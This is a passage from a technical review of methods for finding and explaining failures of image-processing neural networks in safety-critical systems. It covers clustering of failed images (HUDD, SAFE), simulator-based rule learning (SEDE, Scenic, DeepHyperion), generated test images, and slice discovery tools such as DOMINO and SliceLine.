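The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, finds dense regions using two settings, a distance $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points, MinPts. An image with at least MinPts images within distance $\varepsilon$ is a core point. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other belong to the same cluster, as do the other images within $\varepsilon$ of them. DBSCAN labels all other images as noise. A cluster can therefore have any shape. For example, heads at gradually increasing angles could form one long chain of similar neighbours whose two ends look different.

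SAFE sets both parameters automatically. For $\varepsilon$, it sorts the distances from each image to its nearest neighbour and uses the value at which they begin to rise sharply. For MinPts, it tries several values and keeps the one with the highest silhouette index. For one image, this index is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average distance to images in its own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. In one run on the head-pose failures, SAFE set $\varepsilon=0.9$ and MinPts $=9$ and produced 20 clusters.

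The table compares the two methods on the head-pose component. The SAFE figures in the first three rows are medians over ten trainings of the component, but the researchers ran HUDD only once because it is slow.

| | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 17 | 24 |
| Share of failed images to inspect, at five per cluster | 5% | 8% |
| Share of listed trouble values that some cluster captures | 60% | 80% |
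| Time to compute heatmaps or features for a pool of new images | 1,294 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Memory for those heatmaps or features | 8,839 MB | 1.6 MB |

SAFE needs less computation than HUDD and is more thorough by this measure, but it loses information about what influenced the failing component, which matters to a safety analyst. HUDD's heatmaps record that influence. SAFE uses VGG-16, which has no connection with the failing component, to group images by general appearance. The groups may therefore reflect features that do not affect the output, such as eye colour.

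### Ninety-nine pipelines and planted causes

HUDD and SAFE each combine a way of describing images with a way of grouping them, and engineers can replace either part. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, the Luxembourg group compared 99 such combinations, or pipelines, on six automotive components. Four monitor people inside the car: their gaze, whether their eyes are closed, their head pose, and whether a child is alone on the back seat. The other two predict the steering angle and the positions of other cars.

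To score the pipelines, the researchers needed failures with known causes, so they took images that a component had judged correctly and altered them until it failed. They covered part of a face with a hand, a mask, glasses or sunglasses, placed an unfamiliar object on a seat, or made the image noisy, blurred, dark or smaller. Because the component had been right before the change, the change must have caused the failure. This is stronger evidence of cause than most work on natural failures can provide. Not every alteration suited every component, and the test had 29 combinations of component and cause.

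The researchers measured purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster $C$ is the share of its images that have the cause most common in it:

$$P_C=\max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|}$$

where $C_f$ is the set of images in the cluster with cause $f$. A pipeline covers a cause if at least 90 percent of the images in some cluster have it. High purity makes a cluster easy to interpret, and high coverage means that few causes go unnoticed.

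The most successful pipelines all used an ImageNet-trained network without further training, then UMAP, then DBSCAN. UMAP reduces each image's features to two numbers while keeping similar images close together. The table shows the three best pipelines overall. A cause counts as rare here if it accounts for less than 18 percent of the failed images, which was the median share in a separate set of trials with varying proportions.

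| Network supplying the features | Average purity | Causes covered | Rare causes covered | Clusters for the 29 planted causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 85% | 174 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 71% | 179 |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 82% | 161 |

The researchers recommend VGG-16 because it handles rare causes best. It covered more than 90 percent of the causes that each accounted for 5 to 20 percent of the failures. No pipeline did well on causes below 5 percent, partly because of DBSCAN's settings. With MinPts at 9, eight similar images cannot form their own cluster, so the algorithm discards them as noise or adds them to another group.

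Discarding images that fit no cluster leaves a serious gap for safety work. If testers collected few pictures at sunset, failures caused by low sun will be rare among the failed images, even if drivers often encounter low sun on the road. Engineers should therefore look through the discarded images as well as the clusters.

More clusters also take more effort to inspect. VGG-16's 174 clusters covered 28 causes, so each cause appeared in about six clusters, and the head-pose component alone had 77. The researchers estimate that the pipeline saves 91 percent of the inspection effort, assuming that watching a short animation of a whole cluster takes no longer than looking at one image. If an engineer looks at five images per cluster, that is up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving drops to about 56 percent. Pipelines with K-means, an algorithm that divides the data into a set number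 of compact groups, produced only 18 to 24 clusters but missed many more causes.

### Failures that nobody planted

Planted causes vary less than natural ones. Every blurred image in the study had the same amount of blur, and every dark one was dimmed by the same factor, whereas natural dusk and motion blur differ from image to image. Altering the whole image also favors general-purpose features over heatmaps. If two blurred faces have shadows in different places, different pixels may drive the outputs, and HUDD will tend to separate the faces even though blur caused both failures.

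The researchers therefore ran a further test on natural failures of three components, again using simulator settings to define likely causes, such as a head angle close to the border between two poses. The VGG-16 pipeline covered all the causes, and its clusters were 87 percent pure. HUDD's heatmaps, combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, gave purer clusters (92 percent) but covered only 91 percent of the causes. Heatmaps may be more useful for natural failures than the results on planted failures indicate.

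The perfect coverage score comes from a test in which a cluster covered a cause if that cause was the most common one in it, a much easier condition to meet than the 90 percent threshold. The test also included only failures that fitted a cause on the researchers' list, which for the head-pose component meant 865 of the 1,580 failed images. Engineers may most need help with the other 45 percent. One reason the researchers give for why failures fitted no listed cause is that shadows on a face depend on the lamp, the head angle and the brightness together, so no single simulator setting identifies them. The invented head-pose failure, which combines a turned head and a shadow, is of this type.

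A natural failure may not belong in any single group. *GIST* (2023), which clusters inputs in a similar way, states that an input is likely to share several types of fault. DBSCAN puts each image in at most one cluster, so it might put a shadowed, turned head in either "turned head" or "dark face". An engineer who looked at either cluster could then miss that the component fails only when both conditions hold.

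### Whether a cluster has a single cause

A more direct test is to fix the failures in one cluster and see what happens to the others. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports this test on two networks that classify small photographs of animals and vehicles. Taking each network's ten largest clusters one at a time, the researchers added 85 percent of the cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15 percent. The retrained networks correctly classified 67 and 69 percent of these held-out images, all of which they had previously got wrong, but only 28 and 30 percent of the images in the other clusters.

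Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, repeated the test on handwritten digits, driving images, Android apps and film reviews. Retraining on cases from one cluster corrected 67 to 87 percent of the held-out cases from that cluster and 16 to 32 percent of those from other clusters. They tried only three clusters for each kind of data. Still, their result extends the idea beyond images and is independent, whereas much of the earlier evidence comes from the people who developed the methods.

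These experiments show that failures in a cluster tend to respond to the same repair, but not that a describable circumstance caused them. Training on an image usually helps a network with similar images, whatever made it fail. The 2021 experiment also used the correct class and the wrong output as clustering features. Retraining on a cluster of cats mistaken for dogs might therefore fix other cats mistaken for dogs, and do little for misclassified lorries, even if the cats had nothing else in common. A fairer comparison would use random groups of images with the same correct class and wrong output.

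Using clusters to choose new training images has little practical benefit. Retraining raised the head-pose component's accuracy from 44 percent to 68 percent with HUDD and 70 percent with SAFE, but two simpler procedures that selected images without clusters reached 66 and 67 percent. Most of the improvement evidently came from the new images themselves, which the researchers made with two additional face models.

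### Putting a cluster into words

The SAFE researchers tested how well 19 doctoral students could tell what the images in a cluster had in common. Each student saw three sets of 5, 10 and 15 images, drawn from clusters for different components, and ticked the shared features on a list of descriptions. With five images, 89 percent chose correctly, with ten 84 percent, and with fifteen 74 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that fewer images are better, but it gives some support to the rule of inspecting five per cluster.

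Choosing causes from a list made the students' task much easier than an engineer's. A student who can pick "the face is turned between the middle and the left side of the image" from a set of options might not have thought of it unaided. The list contained only causes that the researchers had foreseen, so students could not have chosen an unforeseen one such as "white teeth". HUDD and SAFE also leave out the images that the component judged correctly. Engineers need these images to check whether a shared feature matters. Slice-discovery methods can group correct and incorrect cases together by their embeddings.

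If the cause lies in the training data, the failed images may look ordinary. An engineer may notice that the images in a cluster share a pose, but she has to examine the training data to learn that the pose was rare there.

The clustering has changed little in recent work. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) still uses VGG-16, a network from 2014, to group failures, and counts each group as one fault. Zhang and colleagues use ResNet-50 for images, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN. *CAFD* adds a step that uses CLIP to match each image with ten phrases and calculates how often the component fails when each phrase applies. It combines this score with other signals, such as the component's uncertainty, to predict which unlabelled images will expose faults. On average, it uncovered faults at a rate 18.3 percent higher than earlier methods.

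*CAFD* uses the phrases to choose images for testing, not to explain failures to engineers, but a phrase that often accompanies failure could serve as a first draft of a triggering condition. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) comes closer to practical use because its failure types help warn of car crashes and robot navigation failures before they happen.

Even a good cluster name, such as "heads turned to the left, with a shadow", does not specify how far the head must turn or where the light must be, and an engineer needs both to estimate exposure. SEDE, another tool from the Luxembourg group, starts from these clusters and uses a simulator to look for these limits.

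## Deriving rules for when a network fails, using simulators

A simulator draws each image from a list of settings that already have names and, in many cases, units. In the simulators that IEE built for its in-car components, engineers choose the angle of the head in degrees and the positions of the lamp and the camera. If the settings behind every failure are known, software can find the ranges that separate failures from successes and express them as a rule that people can read. The settings also determine the correct answer for each image, so nobody has to label the images.

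Photographs have no simulator settings from which to learn a rule, so SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) generates simulated images that resemble the photographs on which the network failed and learns a rule from the settings of those images. Fahmy and colleagues tried it on two components that estimate head pose and one that marks 27 points on the eyes, brows, nose and mouth.

### From failed photographs to a rule

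SEDE first runs HUDD on the failed photographs to group them into root-cause clusters, and then handles each cluster separately. To decide whether a simulated image $i$ belongs to a cluster $C$, it computes

$$D_C(i)=\frac{d(i,m_C)}{r_C}$$

Here $d$ is HUDD's distance between heatmaps, $m_C$ is the photograph with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster, and $r_C$ is the distance from $m_C$ to the farthest photograph in the cluster. The image counts as a member if $D_C(i)\le 1$. This measures whether the component processes the image and $m_C$ alike, though a person might not find them similar.

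Three searches follow, each with a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a set of candidates, here 25 lists of settings, combines and slightly changes them to make new ones, and retains the better ones. The first search is for images that belong to the cluster but differ from one another as much as possible. It minimises

$$F(i)=\begin{cases} s(i) & \text{if } D_C(i)\le 1\\ D_C(i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

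where $s(i)$, which is never above 1, measures how similar the settings of image $i$ are to those of the nearest other candidate. An image outside the cluster always scores above 1, so the search first brings candidates into the cluster and then spreads them out. The variety helps to keep irrelevant features, such as eye colour, out of the rule.

The second search looks for a failing image close to each of the 25. Where it has not yet found one, it favours images for which the component's output is uncertain. For each failure, the third search looks for a close image that the component gets right. If the component fails on a head turned by 52 degrees but succeeds on an otherwise similar head turned by 48 degrees, the limit probably lies between those angles. Two images chosen at random would rarely locate it so precisely.

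PART, an existing rule-learning algorithm, then separates the failures from the successes. It builds part of a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule. It sets those images aside and repeats the process on the rest. This gives an ordered list in which the first line that applies decides the prediction. Fahmy and colleagues published this example for head pose:

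| Line | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head turned by more than 50.34 degrees | Failure |
| 2 | Head turned by less than 13.34 degrees | Correct |
| 3 | Head tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30 | Failure |
| 4 | Head tilted by 60 degrees or less | Correct |
| 5 | Anything else | Failure |

Line 3 is redundant, because line 5 would give the same answer without it. PART also ignores any setting whose range is the same for failures and successes. SEDE adds these settings back, using the lowest and highest values found among the failures, and in this example it adds that the person looks up by more than 10 degrees. If $X$ is the upward angle, $Y$ the turn and $Z$ the tilt, the whole rule simplifies to

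$$X>10\ \text{ and }\ \bigl(Y>50.34\ \text{ or }\ (Y\ge 13.34\ \text{ and }\ Z>60)\bigr)$$

Under this rule, the component tends to fail when a driver looks up by more than 10 degrees and either turns her head more than about 50 degrees to her left, or turns it at least 13 degrees while tilting it by more than 60 degrees. An engineer can picture both postures and estimate how often drivers adopt them. But the rule is not evidence that looking up contributes to the failure, because people were also looking up in the similar images that the component judged correctly.

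### How well SEDE's rules hold

HUDD found 31 clusters of failed photographs across the three components. SEDE produced simulated images that belonged to 27 of these clusters, and the researchers analysed 26. For each of the 26, they generated 500 new images that met the cluster's rule and compared the component's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulated images. The two head-pose components were trained with different simulators, a simple one with 13 settings and a detailed one with 23.

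| | Head pose, simple simulator | Head pose, detailed simulator | Face points, simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Clusters reproduced | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Clusters analysed | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy on random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy inside the rules, lowest to highest | 6.2–79.8% | 34.0–66.6% | 2.0–39.2% |
| Accuracy on real photographs | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
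| Gain on real photographs after retraining | 4.5 points | 18.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Search time per cluster | 80 hours | 400 hours | 80 hours |

Accuracy was significantly lower on images that satisfied the rule for 25 of the 26 clusters, but the rules vary widely in how informative they are to an engineer. On average, the head-pose components were right on about half the images that satisfied a rule. Under the weakest head-pose rule, the component was still right on four out of five images, so a safety analyst would overstate the result by recording that the component "fails" in that condition.

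The rules often involve several settings. In 20 of the 26 clusters, at least a quarter of the settings varied less than half as much as in random images.

To test whether the rules could help with repairs, the researchers retrained each component on some of the original training data plus, for each cluster, 50 new images that met its rule. The gains in the table were measured on real photographs and are larger than those from other ways of choosing images. For example, adding the same number of random simulated images changed accuracy by −7.3, +4.5 and −2.7 points, in the order of the table's columns. For each attempt, the researchers retrained the component three times and kept the version that scored best on the test photographs. This probably inflates all the scores somewhat, but the comparison is fair because they did the same for every method.

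Retraining is also the only test that connects the rules to real photographs, though only indirectly. The researchers checked the rules themselves only on simulated images. The head-pose components did much better on random simulated images than on photographs, and the face-point component did much worse. A limit of 50 degrees found in the simulator might therefore be 40 or 60 degrees in a car.

There were also few photographs. Each head-pose component failed on just over 240, or about two dozen per cluster. All of them showed the same person, so some clusters may reflect difficulties specific to that person's face.

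The simulator limits what a rule can describe. The four clusters that SEDE could not reproduce all belonged to components that used the simple simulator. With the detailed simulator, SEDE reproduced one further cluster but found no failing images in it. Fahmy and colleagues suspect jewellery was the cause, because their simulator cannot draw it. The detailed simulator is also slow, taking 100 seconds per image compared with 20 for the simple one. Searching 11 clusters at 400 hours each would take six months on one machine, although engineers can run the searches in parallel.

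### Error tables

When the failed images come from a simulator, the settings behind each failure are already known, so nobody has to search for look-alikes. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) collected the failures of SqueezeDet, a network that detects cars, in an error table with one row per failure and one column per feature. Their image generator placed cars on photographs of roads and had 14 settings, including brightness and the position of each car. They also added columns for features that people would mention, such as the colour of a car or the type of road.

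They used a different analysis for each type of column. For features without a natural order, they counted which values occurred together most often. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera. From this they concluded that the model "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". This is the kind of statement a safety analyst wants, but the evidence for it is weak. The combination accounts for less than 3 percent of the failures, and the table contains only failures, so the component may have handled many similar scenes correctly.

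For numerical features, the paper uses principal component analysis to give each feature a value. It contradicts itself about what a large value means, so an engineer could draw opposite conclusions from the same number. It first explains that a large value means the component fails regardless of that feature, but then takes large values for car position and brightness as a sign that the component is sensitive to them.

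Error tables are more convincing as a guide to further testing. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the generator to the kinds of scene that recurred in the table, they found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random settings. But a method that spread its tries evenly over all the settings found 287, so most of the improvement over random settings did not require the table.

*VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that links error tables to simulators and uses the tables to explain failures or to steer the search for more. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), researchers applied the toolkit to a prototype network for taxiing aircraft, using scenes from a flight simulator. They diagnosed several failures and retrained the network, which raised the share of runs that met the specification from 55 to 86 percent. They noted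 that a 14 percent failure rate was still far too high for a safety-critical system.

### Rules for object detectors

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, used successes as well as failures. They wrote four traffic scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes through ranges and constraints, such as a car 5 to 20 metres ahead. They rendered the images in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and again tested SqueezeDet. For each scenario, they learned rules from 950 images using decision trees and anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which a prediction stays the same even if everything else changes.

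They then added each failure rule to the Scenic program and generated 500 new images. The table shows the most successful rule for each scenario.

| Scenario | Failure rule | Errors in the original scenario | Errors under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car crosses a traffic island | The car is within 8.84 metres, is of one particular model, and is in a certain part of the map | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a junction | The nearer car is within 11.3 metres, the time is after 7:30, and the weather is anything but "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
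| Three cars merge, with the rising sun ahead | The time is before 8:00 and the weather "neutral", with limits on one car's direction and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Cars cut in from both sides | Three cars are of particular models, with three limits on their colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

These rules are more credible than the sentence about white cars because the detector failed more often on the new images when the stated conditions held. The first rule is surprising, since one would expect a nearby car to be easier to detect. The third may reflect the low sun, as the researchers had chosen a spot where the sun rises in front of the camera. The fourth is precise but hard to use, because its car models exist only in the game and an engineer would struggle to say what real situation it represents.

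A network can fail often under the conditions a rule describes even if most of its failures happen outside them. Kim and colleagues report that the failure rules had very low recall, covering few or none of the failures in a separate test set. Rules for success covered much more. In the first scenario, the detector was right on 89 percent of the images in which the other car was more than about 11 metres away, compared with 65 percent overall. Such a rule may be more useful than a failure rule to an engineer who wants to restrict a function to conditions in which it works.

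In the second scenario, the game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera although the program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game did not record these pedestrians as features, so the rules could not include them. Kim and colleagues think this is why the anchors did poorly, and they planned to move to a simulator that gives the user full control.

### Search guided by trees and maps

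NSGAII-DT, a test generator from 2018, learns rules while it searches for failures, whereas the methods above learn them afterwards. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the generator fits decision trees to the simulated scenes tried so far, identifies regions where failures seem likely, and generates more scenes there. It looks for collisions or near-collisions with pedestrians at high speed, so its trees describe conditions that endanger someone, while SEDE's rules concern any wrong output. But concentrating the search on dangerous regions may leave others unexplored.

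DeepHyperion is designed to cover the whole range. The user chooses two or more features, and the software divides their ranges into a grid. It picks an input from a cell at random, changes it slightly, and works out which cell the new input belongs in. Each cell keeps only the input that comes closest to causing a failure, or that causes the clearest one. The finished grid shows where failures occur. Unlike a decision rule, it also shows which combinations the search never reached, because those cells are blank.

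The features have to be meaningful to people. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, three of the researchers looked at sample images and listed four features: boldness, smoothness, breaks in the line, and slant. For each feature, they then looked for a formula that matched their ratings. They dropped smoothness because its best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings. The final maps, which cover images of the digit 5, show that the network is very likely to fail on thin digits that lean to the left.

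Zohdinasab and colleagues mark a cell as a likely failure region if more than 80 percent of the inputs generated for it failed and the lower end of the confidence interval is above 65 percent. With the usual 95 percent interval, a cell in which every input failed would need at least eight inputs to qualify. These percentages do not estimate how often the network would fail in use, because the search keeps altering inputs that have already failed or nearly failed.

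The researchers also tested a network that steers a simulated car. Maps based on the shape of the road, such as the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest one, showed no clear failure region. One appeared when the maps included the car's own behaviour: a car is likely to leave its lane if it drives near the edge and keeps changing its steering. This is hardly a triggering condition, because a car near the edge has already almost left its lane. A safety analyst would still want to know what in the outside world causes the car to drive this way.

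### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

With all these methods, the component may fail on a simulated scene because of how the simulator draws it. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check for this in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. An engineer writes the suspected failure condition as a Scenic program, an algorithm searches labelled real recordings for scenes that match it, and the engineer runs the component on those scenes. If the component performs well on them, the simulator probably caused the failure.

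The alternative is to rebuild each scene on a test track, which takes far more work. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) develops the method for data recorded over time. It points out that even an empty result is informative, because it shows that the collection contains no example of the condition. The method can only check conditions that the labels record. The photographs in SEDE's head-pose tests come with measured head angles, so an engineer with more pictures from the same source could check a limit on the turn of the head. To check a limit on the position of the lamp, somebody would have to record where the light was.

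Another remedy is to make simulated images look more real. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested a component that labels every pixel of a scene. They searched over a simulator's settings and passed each image through a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic images by competing with another that tries to spot fakes. Compared with the alternatives, their method found more varied images on which the component was very inaccurate, and retraining on those images helped the most. The method also keeps the simulator's named settings, so an engineer could still learn rules from them.

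A simulator may also produce unrealistic images, such as a head at an angle that no neck allows, and an analyst learns nothing about driving from a failure on such an image. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) uses rule learning to derive readable rules for the inputs that cause these spurious failures. Its best method averaged 83 percent accuracy on control systems and computer networks. Engineers could use such rules to discard impossible cases before they look for hazards.

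### Image generators in place of simulators

Text-to-image models can draw many things for which a simulator has no setting. An engineer who suspects that jewellery causes failures could generate faces with and without earrings and compare how often the component fails on each. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) applies this idea to a whole operational design domain. The user lists the values of each property that matters, and a template turns every combination into a prompt. Nine head poses, six directions of light and ten types of face give 540 combinations. For larger domains, the method can test a selected subset.

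*RBT4DNN* (2025) starts from written requirements, each of which states a condition on the input and what the component must do when that condition is met. A generator makes images that meet the condition, and the required behavior serves as the correct answer. The researchers found that giving the text of the condition to Flux, a leading image generator, was not enough, and they had to train it further to make its images fit. They evaluated the method on 23 requirements and four datasets, checking whether the images met the condition, looked realistic, showed enough variety and exposed faults.

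The first two of these checks are essential for hazard information. If an image does not show what the prompt describes, the expected answer may be wrong and the component may have made no mistake. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) recounts an earlier finding by Riccio and Tonella that artificial inputs that cause failures are more likely to be invalid when the component under test is good. Such a component has few real weaknesses left to find, so the failures a generator produces may come mainly from invalid inputs.

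Researchers check whether generated images are valid either with software or by asking people. Automatic checks typically measure whether an image resembles the training data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejects these checks because an image can pass even when it no longer matches its label. The researchers instead recruited 364 people and had two of them judge each image. For driving scenes, *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) includes a more specific automatic check, which is meant to detect images where the generator has altered the road, because that would change the correct steering.

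Neither kind of check provides the measurements, such as angles in degrees, that make a simulator's rules precise. An engineer can ask an image generator for a head turned far to the left, but she would have to measure the angle in the resulting image. People who can confirm that a picture shows a turned head in shadow may not be able to tell 48 degrees from 52. Generated images are therefore better for testing whether a suspected condition matters than for finding the angle at which it starts to matter.

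## Searching for high-error conditions in terms that safety engineers choose

Slice discovery methods look for high-error conditions in data such as photographs from a test drive, which lack the named settings that a simulator attaches to its images. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property that people can describe, such as "drivers wearing hats". It is a weak slice if the component fails on it much more often than average. Most slice discovery methods also use the images that the component got right, so unlike HUDD and SAFE, they can compare the error rate under a condition with the rate elsewhere.

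### What counts as a weak slice

Let $e_i$ be 1 if the component fails on image $i$ and 0 if it is right. The error rate of a slice $S$ is then

$$\bar e(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}e_i$$

The slice is weak if a describable property determines which images belong to it and if $\bar e(S)$ exceeds the error rate of the whole dataset, $\bar e(D)$, by a margin chosen to suit the application. One research group requires accuracy at least 10 percentage points lower than on the other images, and another requires an error rate at least 1.5 times the average.

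High error alone is a useless criterion because any collection of failures satisfies it. The 1,580 head-pose images that the 2020 component misjudged have an error rate of 100 percent, but an engineer learns nothing new from putting them in one folder. Looking only at the worst failures can also mislead. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) studied a network that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, with star ratings that contradicted the text, so they revealed mistakes in the data but little about the network.

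The search also needs data that the component did not train on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there give little information about how it will handle new images.

### Clustering first and naming afterwards

One approach is to look for regions of high error among the embeddings and ask afterwards what the images there have in common. Spotlight, d'Eon and colleagues' method, uses the embedding from the last inner layer of the component itself. It places a soft-edged sphere in the space of embeddings and gives each image $x_i$ a weight

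$$k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre and a larger $\tau$ makes the sphere smaller. An optimiser moves and resizes the sphere until the weighted average loss inside it is as high as possible. The weights must add up to a set minimum, which was 2 percent of the dataset for images, so the sphere cannot shrink around a single bad image. To find further regions, the software reduces the losses of images it has already covered and searches again.

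On a network that predicts gender from faces, the first five regions Spotlight found contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight does not name the regions it finds, so d'Eon and colleagues identified these groups by looking at the images.

DOMINO, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in *Domino* (2022), can propose a name as well. It takes its embeddings from CLIP or a similar model that represents images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image came from one of several slices and that each slice has its own typical embeddings $z$, correct classes $y$ and component outputs $\hat y$. The fitting procedure maximises

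$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Raising $\gamma$ makes the slices more uniform in their errors but less uniform in appearance. To name a slice, DOMINO averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. This removes what all pictures in that class, such as faces, have in common. DOMINO then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder.

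Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on 1,235 cases, each built to contain a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and in others a coincidence that the component could rely on did not hold. DOMINO found the known slice in 36 percent of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases for 35 to 41 percent of the slices, depending on their type. The researchers warn that such a tool could give engineers a false sense of security, which is a reasonable worry because DOMINO missed nearly two thirds of the known slices.

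With trained networks and natural images, the component's own embedding recovered the planted slices nearly 15 points less precisely than CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for slices that broke a coincidence, probably because a network that relies on a coincidence also represents it internally.

### How well people name the slices

Somebody has to turn the slice into a statement about the component, whichever tool produced it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this statement right. It used DOMINO, without its automatic names, and PlaneSpot, which reduces each embedding to two numbers before clustering. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, as well as artificial image sets with known weaknesses for testing such tools.

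Fifteen computer-science students looked at slices from a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. They saw 20 images per slice and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. For comparison, some of the "slices" were random selections of failed images. To test each description, the researchers used CLIP to suggest matching photographs and checked the matches by hand. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these photographs than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

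| Images shown | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO slices | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between DOMINO and the random failures was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices seemed as uniform as DOMINO's and were about as easy to describe, but half of the resulting descriptions were wrong. In general, the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent for both tools overall.

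Johnson and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because these tools search for failures, so they may pick the failed members of a group that the network mostly handles well. A slice could consist of missed giraffes standing behind fences even if the network finds most giraffes behind fences. The three students who looked at each slice also gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30 percent. Engineers who know the application might do better, especially if they can check a guess against more images, which several participants asked to do.

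### Choosing the terms first

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, reverses the order by having engineers begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They use it to list dimensions, each with a few possible values. For pedestrians, the dimensions include age, clothing colour, whether the image is blurred and whether something hides part of the person.

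CLIP then labels every image, or every pedestrian cut out of an image, with the best-fitting value on each dimension. This produces a table with one row per pedestrian, a column for each dimension, and a last column that records whether the component failed. The table resembles the error tables that engineers get from a simulator, but it also includes successes, and some of its labels are wrong.

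The next step is to search the table for combinations of values with many failures. The Fraunhofer team uses SliceLine, an algorithm that Sagadeeva and Boehm presented in *SliceLine* (2021) for ordinary tables of data. It scores each slice by

$$\mathrm{score}(S)=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e(S)}{\bar e(D)}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{|D|}{|S|}-1\right)$$

The first term raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. The Fraunhofer team used $\alpha=0.95$. With that value, a slice that contains 5 percent of the data and has five times the average error scores $0.95\times4-0.05\times19=2.85$. A slice with the same error rate but only 1 percent of the data scores $-1.15$, and SliceLine rejects it because the score is below zero. Like DBSCAN's minimum cluster size, this penalty can hide conditions that are rare in the test images but common on the road.

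SliceLine can cover every combination of conditions without evaluating each one. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so once a slice is too small, the algorithm skips every slice formed by adding more conditions to it. The Fraunhofer team considered at most two conditions at a time. With nine yes-or-no dimensions, there are 18 single conditions and 144 pairs, or 162 slices.

### Correcting for wrong labels

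Wrong labels make a weak slice look better than it is. If some of the images labelled "hat" show no hat, and the component has no trouble with those, they pull down the error rate of the group. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let $x$ be the true error rate on images with a hat and $y$ the true rate on images without one. Let $p$ be the share of "hat" labels that are right and $q$ the share of "no hat" labels that are right. The observed error rates are then mixtures of $x$ and $y$:

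$$e_{\text{hat}}=p\,x+(1-p)\,y,\qquad e_{\text{rest}}=(1-q)\,x+q\,y$$

Solving these two equations for $x$ gives the corrected error rate:

$$x=\frac{q\,e_{\text{hat}}-(1-p)\,e_{\text{rest}}}{p+q-1}$$

Suppose the component fails on 33 percent of the images labelled "hat" and on 4 percent of the rest, and that 60 percent of the "hat" labels and 95 percent of the "no hat" labels are right. Then

$$x=\frac{0.95\times0.33-0.40\times0.04}{0.60+0.95-1}=\frac{0.2975}{0.55}\approx0.54$$

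The component's true failure rate is about 54 percent for people with hats and, by the same equations, just over 1 percent for people without them.

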